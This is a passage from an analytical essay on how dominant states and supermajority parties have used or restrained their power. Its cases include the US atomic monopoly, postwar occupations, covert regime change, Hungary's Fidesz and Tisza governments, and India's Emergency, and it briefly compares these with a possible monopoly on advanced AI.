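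Resistance probably did most to end colonial rule, because it made empire expensive and unreliable. By 1945 Britain owed India about £1.3 billion for the war. In 1946 Indian sailors mutinied on dozens of ships, so the government could no longer count on the Indian forces it depended on. That September the viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned that Britain could govern the whole country for only about another year and a half. Lee and Paine add that rebels after 1945 could hope for foreign support, which made mass voting very hard to refuse.

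Colonial governments sometimes decided to leave without having lost a war. Britain crushed the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya, hanging more than 1,000 people and detaining tens of thousands without trial, yet Kenya became independent in 1963. Many small colonies became independent without serious revolts once their larger neighbours had done so. This seems to be largely because governments expected endless trouble and little return from holding one restless colony after another. Even in the 1860s, Mill thought Britain gained little from its colonies except prestige.

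Conscience mattered too, mainly by limiting how much violence governments could use. In 1959 guards at Hola camp in Kenya beat 11 detainees to death, and members of both main parties condemned it in Parliament. Iain Macleod, who became colonial secretary that October, later said Hola had helped convince him that Britain must leave Africa quickly. But conscience had seldom been enough to make Britain leave while it could still hold on easily. After the Amritsar massacre of 1919, the government forced the responsible general, Reginald Dyer, to retire, but admirers in Britain and India raised about £26,000 for him, and Britain kept India until 1947.

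## What did the United States do when it had no equal?

In 1945 Britain was deep in debt and losing its hold on India, while the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with atomic bombs. Over the next few years the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, did not attack the Soviet Union, and helped two defeated enemies become democracies. People who hope a dominant power will restrain itself cite this case more than any other, but they tend to overestimate how much power the bomb gave the United States over the Soviet Union. American governments also showed much less restraint in weaker countries.

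### How much power did the bomb give?

In August 1945 an officer told an American general to expect about three atomic bombs a month, according to a transcript in *The Third Shot and Beyond* (2012). At that rate the country would have had more than 80 by the end of 1947. But the war ended, many of the scientists went home, and production slumped until about 1948. The table compares the Department of Energy's declassified figures with Gartner's figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

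| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The arsenal was less ready for use than even the lower figures suggest. Early in 1947 none of the bombs were fully assembled, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In September 1945 the air force had asked for at least 123 bombs.

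In May 1949 a committee of senior officers assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), estimated that the first attacks could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure 4 million more. The committee did not think the attacks alone would make the Soviet Union surrender, seriously weaken its leaders' control, or stop its armies from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947 and could not have held those armies back.

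American power did not deter Joseph Stalin from blocking the roads and railways to the western half of Berlin in June 1948. The Americans and British flew in food and coal for almost a year rather than fight their way through.

The atomic monopoly did not give the United States decisive power over the Soviet Union, which could have answered an attack by overrunning America's allies. Better evidence of restraint may be that American leaders let weapons production fall when they could have tried to build a decisive arsenal. But they may have thought there was no hurry, since many expected the monopoly to last much longer than the four years it did.

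### The offer to give up the bomb

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling atomic weapons made between July 1944 and June 1946. The most important American one came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. They doubted that inspectors could catch a government secretly making bombs in its own factories, so they proposed that an international authority own the dangerous materials and plants everywhere (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). If a government then seized a plant or opened its own mine, everyone would know it was trying to make bombs.

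Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties for violators. According to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, no member of the Security Council could have vetoed these penalties. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in both the Council and the new authority, so the veto was its main protection.

The two governments also disagreed about who should go first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, after other countries had opened their mines and laboratories to foreigners. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and destroying existing stocks within three months. Either order would have left one side exposed if the other broke its word. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes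 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet agreement. Stalin had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb, so he might have refused any plan that stopped them. They tested one in August 1949.

The offer was still remarkable, since few states have proposed handing their most powerful weapon to an international body. It was also fairly safe for the United States, which would have known how to make bombs even if the plan had collapsed.

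American officials were less generous to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In August 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets even with allies. The two countries had agreed during the war that neither would use the bomb on anyone else without the other's consent. This was a check on the United States, at least on paper, but in January 1948 American negotiators persuaded Britain to give up its right to consent.

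### Why was there no preventive war?

Some people wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use the threat of war to press the Soviet Union to accept international government. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* interprets the same statements as a conditional threat that he hoped would prevent war. The disagreement matters for Russell's reputation, but on either reading the threat could work only if the Soviet Union thought war might happen.

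Preventive war also had supporters in the American armed forces. According to the historian Gentile, the idea was widespread and influenced postwar planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first offended a strong national ideal. A few spoke more openly once the Soviet Union had the bomb. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should consider starting a war for the sake of peace. Time's *Background For War* reports that Truman stopped officials from talking this way, and that the air force suspended a general who had offered to carry out such an attack. In 1953 a committee under the retired general James Doolittle proposed giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or face attack. Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent* recounts that President Eisenhower quickly rejected the proposal.

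According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The small stockpile and the Soviet army are enough to explain Truman's caution before 1949, so it is hard to tell how much morality added. Eisenhower's case is more revealing because the United States had 841 bombs by 1952, while the Soviet Union still had little ability to hit American cities. But he also had practical objections. In 1954 he asked his officers what anyone would do with a ruined country stretching from central Europe to the Pacific. His moral aversion was real, but he did not treat it as absolute, and in 1953 he had privately wondered whether a duty to future generations might one day require the United States to start the war at the best moment.

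### Japan and West Germany

The occupations of Japan and western Germany after 1945 are a better test of how American leaders used power, because hardly anyone there could resist them. In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who governed Japan for the Allies, rejected a conservative draft constitution from the Japanese cabinet. His staff wrote another in about a week, partly to finish before an 11-nation commission could interfere. Their draft took political power from the emperor, made the cabinet answer to an elected parliament and gave women equal rights.

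Japan's parliament debated the draft constitution for months and added, among other things, a right to a minimum standard of living. But it could not have rejected the main principles, and American censors stopped newspapers from reporting who had written them. The Japanese therefore got a deliberative constitution, but they could change only its details through debate.

German politicians had a little more freedom. In 1948 the United States, Britain and France told the heads of the western German states to call an assembly to write a constitution. The Germans feared that this would make the division of their country permanent, so they insisted on a provisional "Basic Law", approved by the state parliaments instead of by referendum. The Allies eventually agreed. The Americans were less flexible on economic policy. In 1946 the American military governor, Lucius Clay, demanded that the state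 of Hesse hold a separate vote on public ownership of its main industries. About 72 per cent voted in favour, but Clay's administration then held up most of the change.

No Japanese or German institution could overrule the occupiers on issues the occupiers really cared about. But the Americans gave up that power when the occupations ended, in Japan in 1952 and in West Germany in 1955, though large American garrisons stayed. Both countries have been democracies ever since.

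The United States had important bases on the Japanese island of Okinawa. American officers governed the island until 1972 and could overrule its legislature. After voters in the capital, Naha, elected a mayor who opposed the American presence, the American high commissioner changed the rules in 1957 so that the city council could remove the mayor.

One common explanation is that the United States needed strong allies against the Soviet Union. This helps explain why it paid for their recovery, but Japan's main political reforms began before the Cold War had properly started. Later the rivalry made American officials less liberal. They encouraged a purge of suspected communists in 1950, and from 1958 the CIA secretly gave money to conservative Japanese politicians.

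Conditions inside the two countries also helped. Another Carnegie Endowment analysis (2003) cites effective state institutions, modern societies and some earlier experience with democracy. Korea is a rough comparison. American forces governed the south from 1945 to 1948 and held an election there too, but the new president, Syngman Rhee, soon became authoritarian. Korea was much poorer than Japan and had been its colony for 35 years. The Americans had also planned far less for Korea, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of local conditions from that of the occupiers' effort.

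Many of the planners sincerely believed in democracy, and they also thought dictatorship had caused the war. In West Germany and most of Japan, their belief in democracy therefore fit with what they thought American security required. In Okinawa the two conflicted, and the generals kept control for 27 years.

### Can a leading state tie its own hands?

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains American restraint as a bargain between unequal states. After a major war, the winner can dominate the other states, withdraw, or try to build an order they will accept. Domination is difficult because weaker states resist, hide their plans or look for other protectors. They will cooperate more willingly if the winner joins institutions that limit what it can do and give them a say. The winner gives up some of what it could take now in return for rules that favour it and may last after its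 lead has shrunk.

Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and thought the last went furthest in using institutions to restrain the strongest victor. The United States helped set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, gave Western Europe large sums under the Marshall Plan, and promised to defend its allies through NATO. He argued that democracies find such bargains easier to make because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their politicians and see when policy is about to change. American courts and legislators could also stop a president. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and he gave them back at once.

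The leading state is protecting itself against future decline, like a ruler who shares power for fear of losing it. In 1945 American officials knew that Europe and Japan would recover and that the American share of the world economy would fall, but an actor with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI might expect no such decline.

Critics object that the institutions bound the United States only when it wanted them to. It had a veto in the Security Council and enough votes to block major decisions at the IMF. In 1971 President Nixon, without consulting foreign governments, stopped exchanging their dollars for gold, which had been a central promise of the postwar monetary system. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The American government rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security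 Council resolution calling on it to comply.

The United States did sometimes comply with rulings against it. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, President George W. Bush withdrew them. The European Union had been about to retaliate with more than $2 billion of tariffs, whereas Nicaragua had no way to enforce its victory. Institutions seem to have restrained the United States much better when their other members could retaliate.

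Randall Schweller, another political scientist, argued that fear of the Soviet Union explains most of this cooperation, because the United States needed allies and they needed American troops. Ikenberry could reply that plans for the IMF dated from 1944, before the alliance with the Soviet Union broke down, and that NATO survived the end of the Cold War. But Ikenberry's theory is mainly about bargains with powerful or useful states, and many of the governments that the United States tried to overthrow were neither.

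### What did it do in weaker countries?

Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 70 American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them secret and six open. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) discusses her findings in detail. The secret attempts put an American-backed government in power 25 times (39 per cent), compared with about two thirds of the time for the open ones. The secret ones were most likely to succeed against weak democratic allies. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of the book, quotes her finding that 44 of the 64 secret attempts supported authoritarian forces and at least six targeted liberal democracies.

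O'Rourke thinks American leaders acted for security and paid little attention to whether a government was democratic. Grauer doubts that this explains why they persisted. None of the 18 covert attempts to weaken or split the Soviet bloc succeeded until 1989, when the Soviet army withdrew from Afghanistan, yet officials kept starting new ones. Rovner suggests that leaders may take long shots when they can deny responsibility. If so, public opinion constrained what American presidents did abroad, but they could partly avoid it through secrecy. People in the target countries had even less chance to object. According to O'Rourke's figures, those countries were more likely to suffer civil wars or mass killings afterwards.

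Showing that interventions caused dictatorship is harder, because the superpowers may have chosen countries where democracy was already in trouble. Easterly, Satyanath and Berger (2008), in *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy*, tried to solve this problem with data on 127 countries between 1950 and 1989. They recorded whether a superpower had installed or propped up a leader in each five-year period and measured democracy in the next. The CIA had helped to install a leader in 24 countries, and Soviet intelligence had in 16.

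They used geography to separate the effect of intervention from the choice of where to intervene. The United States was less likely to intervene close to Moscow, where it expected stiff resistance. If distance from Moscow affected democracy only by changing the likelihood of American intervention, comparing near and distant countries would show the effect of intervention. They also allowed for earlier democracy, income, growth and continent. For Soviet interventions, they used the area that the United States already protected in May 1945, where the Soviet Union was less likely to intervene.

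American interventions reduced democracy by 36 per cent in the following five years, and Soviet ones by 33 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main weakness is the assumption about geography, since distance from Moscow could affect politics in ways the other variables miss. The result also depends partly on the measure of democracy. Easterly and his co-authors mainly used a strict test that required office to change hands after an election. On the Polity index, which relies on experts' judgments, the American effect was smaller and not always statistically significant. After an American intervention, countries often counted as democracies on the Polity index but not under the stricter test.

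In *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?*, the published version, Berger, Corvalan and colleagues (2013) confirmed that democracy declined after the United States supported a leader. The estimated Soviet effect was similar in size but less reliable. They also found that the damage faded once an intervention ended, so long interventions did much more harm than short ones.

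Monten and Downes, in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied 70 cases in the twentieth century in which one state removed another's leader, and compared them with similar countries that had kept their leaders. The Belfer Center's summary of the research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports little democratic gain on average. Democracies did no better than dictatorships when they intervened, and the United States did no better than other democracies. The worst method was to remove a leader and leave the rest of the regime in place. American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 brought to power men who ruled as dictators. Holding elections and building new institutions worked better, but mainly in rich, fairly homogeneous countries with some history of democracy. Japan and West Germany had those advantages, so they are weak evidence of what intervention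 usually does.

Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, thinks Downes and Monten may have missed some successes because they left out peace settlements, such as the one in Bosnia, and countries such as El Salvador, where the United States pushed an existing ally to hold fairer elections. They also left out many failed attempts, and including those would probably make the results less favorable. When they compared intervention cases only with closely matched countries, they still found a positive effect from efforts to build democratic institutions, but the evidence was weak.

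The two sets of studies are reasonably consistent. Propping up a friendly leader tends to make a country less democratic, while overthrowing a leader usually makes little difference and occasionally makes it more democratic. American voters kept their own rights throughout, much as British voters had while their government ruled India.

### After 1991

The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed the main explanation for many of these operations and the country most able to stop them. The journalist Kinzer observes that the United States then went back to removing leaders by open force, as in Iraq and Libya. It still lacked decisive power over the whole world, since Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons and China had some too. But it could usually win a war it chose to start against a small state without nuclear weapons.

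In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and Washington accepted the refusal but still invaded from Kuwait. Iraq then held elections, but it also had a civil war between religious communities. A decade later Iraq was barely more democratic than before, according to the Belfer Center summary, and more than 100,000 civilians had died. American courts sometimes protected foreigners. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that prisoners at the naval base in Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, although some had already been there for six years.

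In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Terms of Engagement*, from Harvard's Ash Center, notes that the operation raised questions about whether it was legal and whether democracy would follow. Maduro's vice-president took over, so this began as the kind of intervention with the worst record for producing democracy in Downes and Monten's data. PBS's *Iran, Venezuela, Cuba* (2026) reports that by March President Trump was calling the operation "perfect" and suggesting that Cuba might be next.

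Yet many countries became democracies while the United States had no rival. Carles Boix, in *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), argues that rising incomes make democracy more likely only if the great powers allow it. The conservative monarchies that dominated Europe after 1815 helped one another crush liberal revolts. During the Cold War the United States supported democracy in rich allied countries, but often preferred dictators in poor ones where communists might win elections. This would explain why it supported democracy in West Germany but helped to destroy it in Guatemala. After 1991 it had less reason to fear elections in poor countries.

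Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (2017) finds that waves of regime change followed sudden shifts in power between leading states. A rising power can impose its system by force, reward governments that adopt it, or look so successful that others copy it. Democracy spread after the First World War and again after the Soviet collapse, though many of the new democracies failed once the early pressure and enthusiasm faded. Most of the new democracies of the 1990s emerged without an American invasion, so the United States could have had a large influence even though its interventions had poor results. Such influence does not always favour democracy. In the 1930s, when democracies were struggling with the Depression and Germany seemed to be recovering quickly, politicians in much of Europe and Latin America copied fascism.

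## What do elected governments do when they can rewrite the constitution alone?

A party can come close to decisive power in its own country by winning enough seats. In Hungary, two thirds of the members of parliament can change the constitution without the approval of a second chamber, state legislatures or a referendum. A party with that majority can respond to a defeat in court by changing the law that the court applied. It still has to worry about voters, foreign money and its own members.

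Two bitterly opposed parties have held this power in Hungary. Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, had it for most of the time from 2010 to 2026. Tisza, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won it in April 2026 after promising to dismantle what Fidesz had built.

### What Fidesz did with two thirds

An earlier Hungarian government had tried to prevent one party from writing a constitution alone. The Socialists and their liberal partners won 72 per cent of the seats in 1994, and the next year they added a rule that four fifths of parliament had to agree on how to draft any new constitution. But two thirds could repeal the rule, and Fidesz did so within months of winning 263 of 386 seats in 2010. Fidesz had not campaigned on a new constitution, but parliament passed one in April 2011, five weeks after receiving the draft, without the support of any opposition party.

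Fidesz dealt with the Constitutional Court in much the same way. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on large severance payments. Fidesz changed the constitution so that the court could no longer review most tax and budget laws, then passed the tax again. It also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and gave itself control of the nominations. A 2013 amendment barred the court from judging the content of constitutional amendments.

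In 2011 Fidesz lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior ones. The EU's top court ruled against this in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. András Baka, the chief justice, had criticised the changes. Fidesz ended his term three years early by renaming his court and setting a new qualification that he did not meet.

Fidesz also prepared for losing power. According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the constitution reserved about 35 areas, including taxation and family policy, for "cardinal laws" that only a two-thirds majority could change. A later government with an ordinary majority would have had to keep Fidesz's policies in those areas. Many of Fidesz's appointees had terms of six, nine or twelve years, while parliament's term is four.

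*Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes how some of these appointees could have brought down a new government. Parliament needed the consent of a three-member Fiscal Council to pass a budget, so two members could block it. If there was no budget by 31 March, the president could dissolve parliament and call an election. Fidesz had chosen the president and all three council members, one of whom had a term until 2034.

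Scheppele also estimates that Orbán's loyalists took over 80 per cent of media outlets. Opposition parties could campaign and win seats throughout, but they reached voters mainly through the internet, a few independent outlets and rallies.

### A voting system that helped whoever came first

In 2011 Fidesz cut parliament to 199 seats, 106 for local districts and 93 for national party lists. It drew the district boundaries itself and abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties had been able to combine against it.

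The new system also included "winner compensation". If the candidates in a district get 30,000, 20,000 and 5,000 votes, the winner takes the seat, and the 25,000 votes for the losers count towards their parties' national lists, which is a common way of compensating smaller parties. In Hungary, the winner's party also adds to its list the 9,999 votes that its candidate did not need to beat the runner-up. A party that wins most districts comfortably therefore gets extra list seats as well.

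| Election | Largest party | Share of list votes (%) | Share of seats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old system) | Fidesz | 52.7 | 68.1 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9 | 66.8 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3 | 66.8 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2 | 70.9 |

In 2014 Fidesz's vote share fell by almost eight percentage points, but it kept two thirds of the seats. It lost that supermajority in by-elections in 2015, and for three years it could not amend the constitution alone. In November 2016 Orbán tried to amend the constitution to forbid the resettlement of migrants under EU quotas, but fell two votes short. He passed a similar amendment in 2018, after the next election restored his two-thirds majority.

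The system worked for Fidesz as long as its opponents were divided and less popular, but by the election of 12 April 2026 they were neither. Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts and 141 seats in total, on a record turnout of 79.6 per cent (bne IntelliNews, *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza*, 2026). Fidesz got 38.6 per cent of the vote and 52 seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that the result was almost the same as in 2022 with the parties swapped.

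PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that Tisza campaigned against corruption, failing public services, a stagnant economy and rising prices, while Orbán warned that his opponents would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. The EU could not repeal Orbán's laws, but it had withheld billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law, which made the economy worse.

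Orbán conceded defeat after 16 years in power, so elections could still check him, unlike the courts, the president or the public broadcaster. He may have found it easier to concede because his appointees were due to stay in office for years.

### What Tisza did with the same power

Tisza's first constitutional amendment, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Earlier terms counted, so Orbán, who had served 20 years, could not return. The limit applies to Magyar too, but it cannot force him out before 2034.

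The next amendment went much further. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected in 2024, and barred anyone from serving more than 12 years in parliament, which will prevent 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing at the next election. It also made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, which removed four of the 15, including the court's president, a founding member of Fidesz.

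Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July, but reports of the vote differ. Bluewin, a Swiss news site, reports 139 members in favour and six abstaining. The Associated Press story on KIRO 7 reports six against, as does *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending his term as head of state* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026), which adds that nobody abstained. Six against is very probably right, because Fidesz boycotted the vote and the only other opposition party, the radical-right Our Homeland, has six seats.

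The same amendment also reduced the governing majority's power in some ways. It let the Constitutional Court review tax and budget laws again and choose its own president, and gave judges more say in choosing the head of the Supreme Court. It also reduced the number of subjects that need a two-thirds vote and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget. Both changes help Tisza now, but they would also help any later government with a smaller majority.

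In *Hungary* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts that Tisza had a mandate to repair the damage, but objects to how it did so. The public had five days to comment. The constitution already allowed parliament to impeach a president, and the new retirement age resembled the one Fidesz had used against judges in 2011. Komuves, a Reuters reporter, writes that Amnesty International's Hungarian branch thought Sulyok unworthy of his office but considered impeachment "better and fairer". Fidesz called the amendment constitutional revenge and an attack on democracy.

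Impeachment had a drawback for Tisza because the Constitutional Court would have decided the case, and Fidesz had chosen all its judges. Baka, the chief justice whom Fidesz had removed, made the best-known defence of the amendment. According to Lidovky.cz, he told a news agency that a country with a functioning rule of law could not use such exceptional measures, but that Hungary under Orbán had become a captured state. He argued that officials like Sulyok were there to help the old system survive an election defeat, not to limit the government's power.

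Poland gives this argument some support. Its present government won a narrow majority in 2023 and has spent three years trying to restore independent courts, but a president and a constitutional court aligned with the previous ruling party have blocked much of what it has tried. Scheppele thinks strictly following the existing rules can protect the people who abused them.

The problem is that the governing party decides when the state is captured and when the emergency is over. Fidesz also claimed in 2010 that voters had given it a mandate for a revolution. Tisza has a better claim, because Magyar promised during the campaign to remove Sulyok, and around 70 per cent of Hungarians supported removing him. But popular support does little to protect officials whose job is to tell a popular government that it is wrong. Critics also fear that the amendment will set a precedent for removing other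 officials, though Fidesz arguably set that precedent with Baka in 2011 and Tisza has confirmed it.

### Since July 2026

Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July. Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "no constitutional means" of acting against it. On 11 August parliament elected Baka to replace him by 140 votes to six, with Fidesz again absent. Baka warned in his speech that day that a constitution made only by the current majority would repeat the old mistake (translated in The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?*).

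Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, for an opinion in May. It promised an urgent answer, then postponed the case until October, and then postponed it again. Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the commission will now consider it on 11 and 12 December, nearly five months after Sulyok left office. Advice that comes that late cannot be much of a check, even on a government that cares about the commission's opinion.

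A bill that Tisza introduced in November would let opposition members speak before the day's business only once a week, instead of at every sitting as they can now. The prime minister, other ministers and the president could still do so at every sitting. Members replying to a personal attack would get one minute instead of two. If three members of a party's group broke the rules on such replies, the chair could bar the whole group from making them for a month. These details come from Világgazdaság's *Eddig bírták* (2026), a hostile account whose headline accuses Tisza of muzzling its opponents. Tisza says the bill would make debates more focused and replace the arbitrary fines of the Fidesz years. Shorter speeches may well improve debates, but it is harder to see why only the opposition should speak less often. If parliament passes the bill, it will take effect in February 2027.

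Magyar has also begun work on a new constitution. Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* describes a planned 40-member council. The governing party would choose ten members, opposition groups in parliament six, and parties outside parliament four. The rest would come from civil society, the legal profession and academia. This is much more consultation than Fidesz allowed in 2011, but the council could only advise. The government would write the text, and Tisza could pass it alone. Magyar says he intends to hold a referendum but has not set a date.

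He also wants to make it harder for each new two-thirds majority to amend the constitution. But as the history of the four-fifths rule shows, if two thirds can repeal that protection, the next supermajority will be able to do what Fidesz did in 2010. The new constitution would have to protect the amendment rule itself, perhaps by requiring a referendum to change it.

### Will Tisza make such majorities unlikely?

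Tisza's most important promise is to replace the voting system that gave it 71 per cent of the seats. In July its deputy group leader, Márton Melléthei-Barna, told 24.hu that within two years the party wanted a more proportional system, in which no single party would be likely to win two thirds of the seats, according to the Slovak news site Topky.sk. At a conference in November he said Tisza was willing to give up rules that now favour it, including winner compensation, according to Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026).

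Abolishing winner compensation might not be enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. Tisza won 96 district seats, so it needed only 37 of the 93 list seats to reach the threshold of 133, and it won 45. Dividing all 199 seats proportionally among the three parties that got into parliament would have given Tisza about 109, enough to govern but 24 short of two-thirds.

Tisza may still delay, because with support near 70 per cent it would probably win another huge majority under the present rules. But those rules would also give Fidesz a huge majority if it recovered, and if Tisza feared that, it would want to change them. This insurance motive will be strongest if Tisza's popularity falls while it still has the votes to act. Some of Tisza's proposals also suit the party. For example, Melléthei-Barna wants to abolish postal voting because of past abuses and let Hungarians abroad vote in person.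 In April, ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries gave 84 per cent of their postal votes to Fidesz.

At the same conference, Fruzsina Gárdos-Orosz, a state secretary in Magyar's justice ministry, said that only self-restraint now limits a two-thirds majority. Infostart's *Új választási szabályokról beszélt a Tisza Párt frakcióvezető-helyettese* (2026) reports that she wants the new constitution to include checks that would work under any voting system. Hungary also has a financial reason to fight corruption and restore judicial independence, because the EU has agreed to release €16.4 billion on those conditions.

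Tisza has governed Hungary for seven months, and recoveries like Hungary's have often not lasted. Scheppele cites a study of 102 attempts to reverse a slide into autocracy between 1900 and 2023, and nearly 70 per cent of them produced a democracy. But later research on the past 30 years found that 90 per cent of democracies that had recovered from such a slide began another within five years.

### India's founders and the Emergency

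India's Congress party was even more dominant when it wrote a constitution, and it gave the vote to more people than it had to. After partition in 1947, Congress held about 82 per cent of the seats in the Constituent Assembly, according to Granville Austin's *The Indian Constitution* (1966). Provincial legislators had chosen the assembly, and only a minority of adults had been able to vote for those legislators. More than four fifths of the population was illiterate, and Congress could have kept property or literacy tests for voting, as many countries had done.

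India's Constituent Assembly gave the vote to every adult citizen, and officials registered about 173 million people for the first general election. The constitution listed fundamental rights, let courts strike down laws that violated them, and allowed citizens to take such cases straight to the Supreme Court. The Congress party made B. R. Ambedkar, one of its fiercest critics, chairman of the drafting committee. Members moved more than 2,000 amendments over nearly three years, although Congress settled many of the hardest disputes in its own party meetings.

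Conviction seems to have mattered a good deal in India's adoption of universal suffrage. The Congress party had called for it since the late 1920s, before it had the power to grant it. But Congress also expected to win, so sharing power with voters was not much of a sacrifice. In the 1951–52 election it took 45 per cent of the vote and 364 of 489 seats. The courts gave Congress more trouble, ruling against land reform and press restrictions. In 1951, only 17 months after the constitution had come into force, Congress amended it to protect such laws.

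The founders' constitution also allowed later governments to suspend many rights in an emergency. H. V. Kamath, a member of the assembly, compared these powers to those that had helped Hitler destroy German democracy.

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi used emergency powers on 25 June 1975, 13 days after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice, cancelled her election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. The government censored newspapers and detained about 110,000 people without trial. Her Congress party held two thirds of the seats in parliament, and many opposition members were in jail. Parliament changed the election law retroactively to make her election valid, postponed the election due in 1976 and barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments. To meet quotas, officials forced or pressured millions of people to be sterilised.

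The Supreme Court resisted a little. In 1973 it had ruled, by seven votes to six, that parliament could not destroy the constitution's basic structure, and in November 1975 it used this doctrine to strike down an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. But it upheld her election under the newly amended election law. In 1976 it ruled by four to one that prisoners could not challenge their detention, and the government later passed over the dissenting judge for chief justice.

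In January 1977, Gandhi called an election and released most of her opponents. No general or foreign power had forced her to. She may have wanted to restore her democratic reputation or to limit the influence of her son Sanjay and his circle. But she also seems to have believed reports that she would win, which would make the election another case of a ruler miscalculating. Congress fell to 154 of 542 seats, Gandhi lost her own, and she left office.

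The next government did what Tisza is now promising to do. A 1978 amendment allowed domestic emergencies only in response to armed rebellion, and required the cabinet's written advice and the approval of two thirds of those voting in each house. Ministers had also wanted to require a referendum before parliament could change the constitution's basic features, but Congress still controlled the upper house and rejected that part. Gandhi won more than 350 seats in 1980 and her son Rajiv won more than 400 in 1984, yet neither imposed another national emergency. India's checks therefore survived a leader who had overridden them, although her defeat in 1977 had shown her successors that voters might punish them for doing the same.

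### How often do elected leaders weaken checks?

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A 4 per cent chance of decline in an ordinary year, for example, would rise to 7 per cent, so most emergencies would still end without serious decline. The result does not prove that emergency powers cause the damage, because a riot or war might cause both the emergency and the decline, and leaders who already want more power may look for an excuse to declare an emergency. Orbán governed under emergency powers for most of the period after March 2020, first because of the pandemic and then because of the war in Ukraine, but he had weakened most of the checks on him long before.

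When a democracy is dismantled today, its elected leaders are usually responsible. Lührmann and Lindberg's *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019) attributes about 70 per cent of the episodes of democratic decline since 1994 to leaders who came to power legally and then gradually undermined democratic rules. The data come from V-Dem, a Gothenburg-based project that combines ratings from thousands of experts. V-Dem's 2025 report counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2024. Of these, 27 were democracies when the decline began, and only nine of those 27 still were.

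Experts may have become gloomier, however. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. V-Dem's researchers replied that such signs miss the subtler ways leaders tilt elections. Both sides can cite Hungary, which V-Dem had classed as an autocracy since 2018 and where the ruling party lost a 2026 election under rules it had written for itself.

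## Do small ruling groups go on deliberating among themselves?

Hungarian voters could still remove Fidesz, but when a junta or ruling party has abolished competitive elections, only its own members can restrain its leader. They have good reason to try, since a leader who no longer needs them can dismiss them and sometimes have them killed. Yet many groups that began by arguing and voting have ended up under one man's control, a change political scientists call the personalisation of power.

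### When can colleagues restrain a leader?

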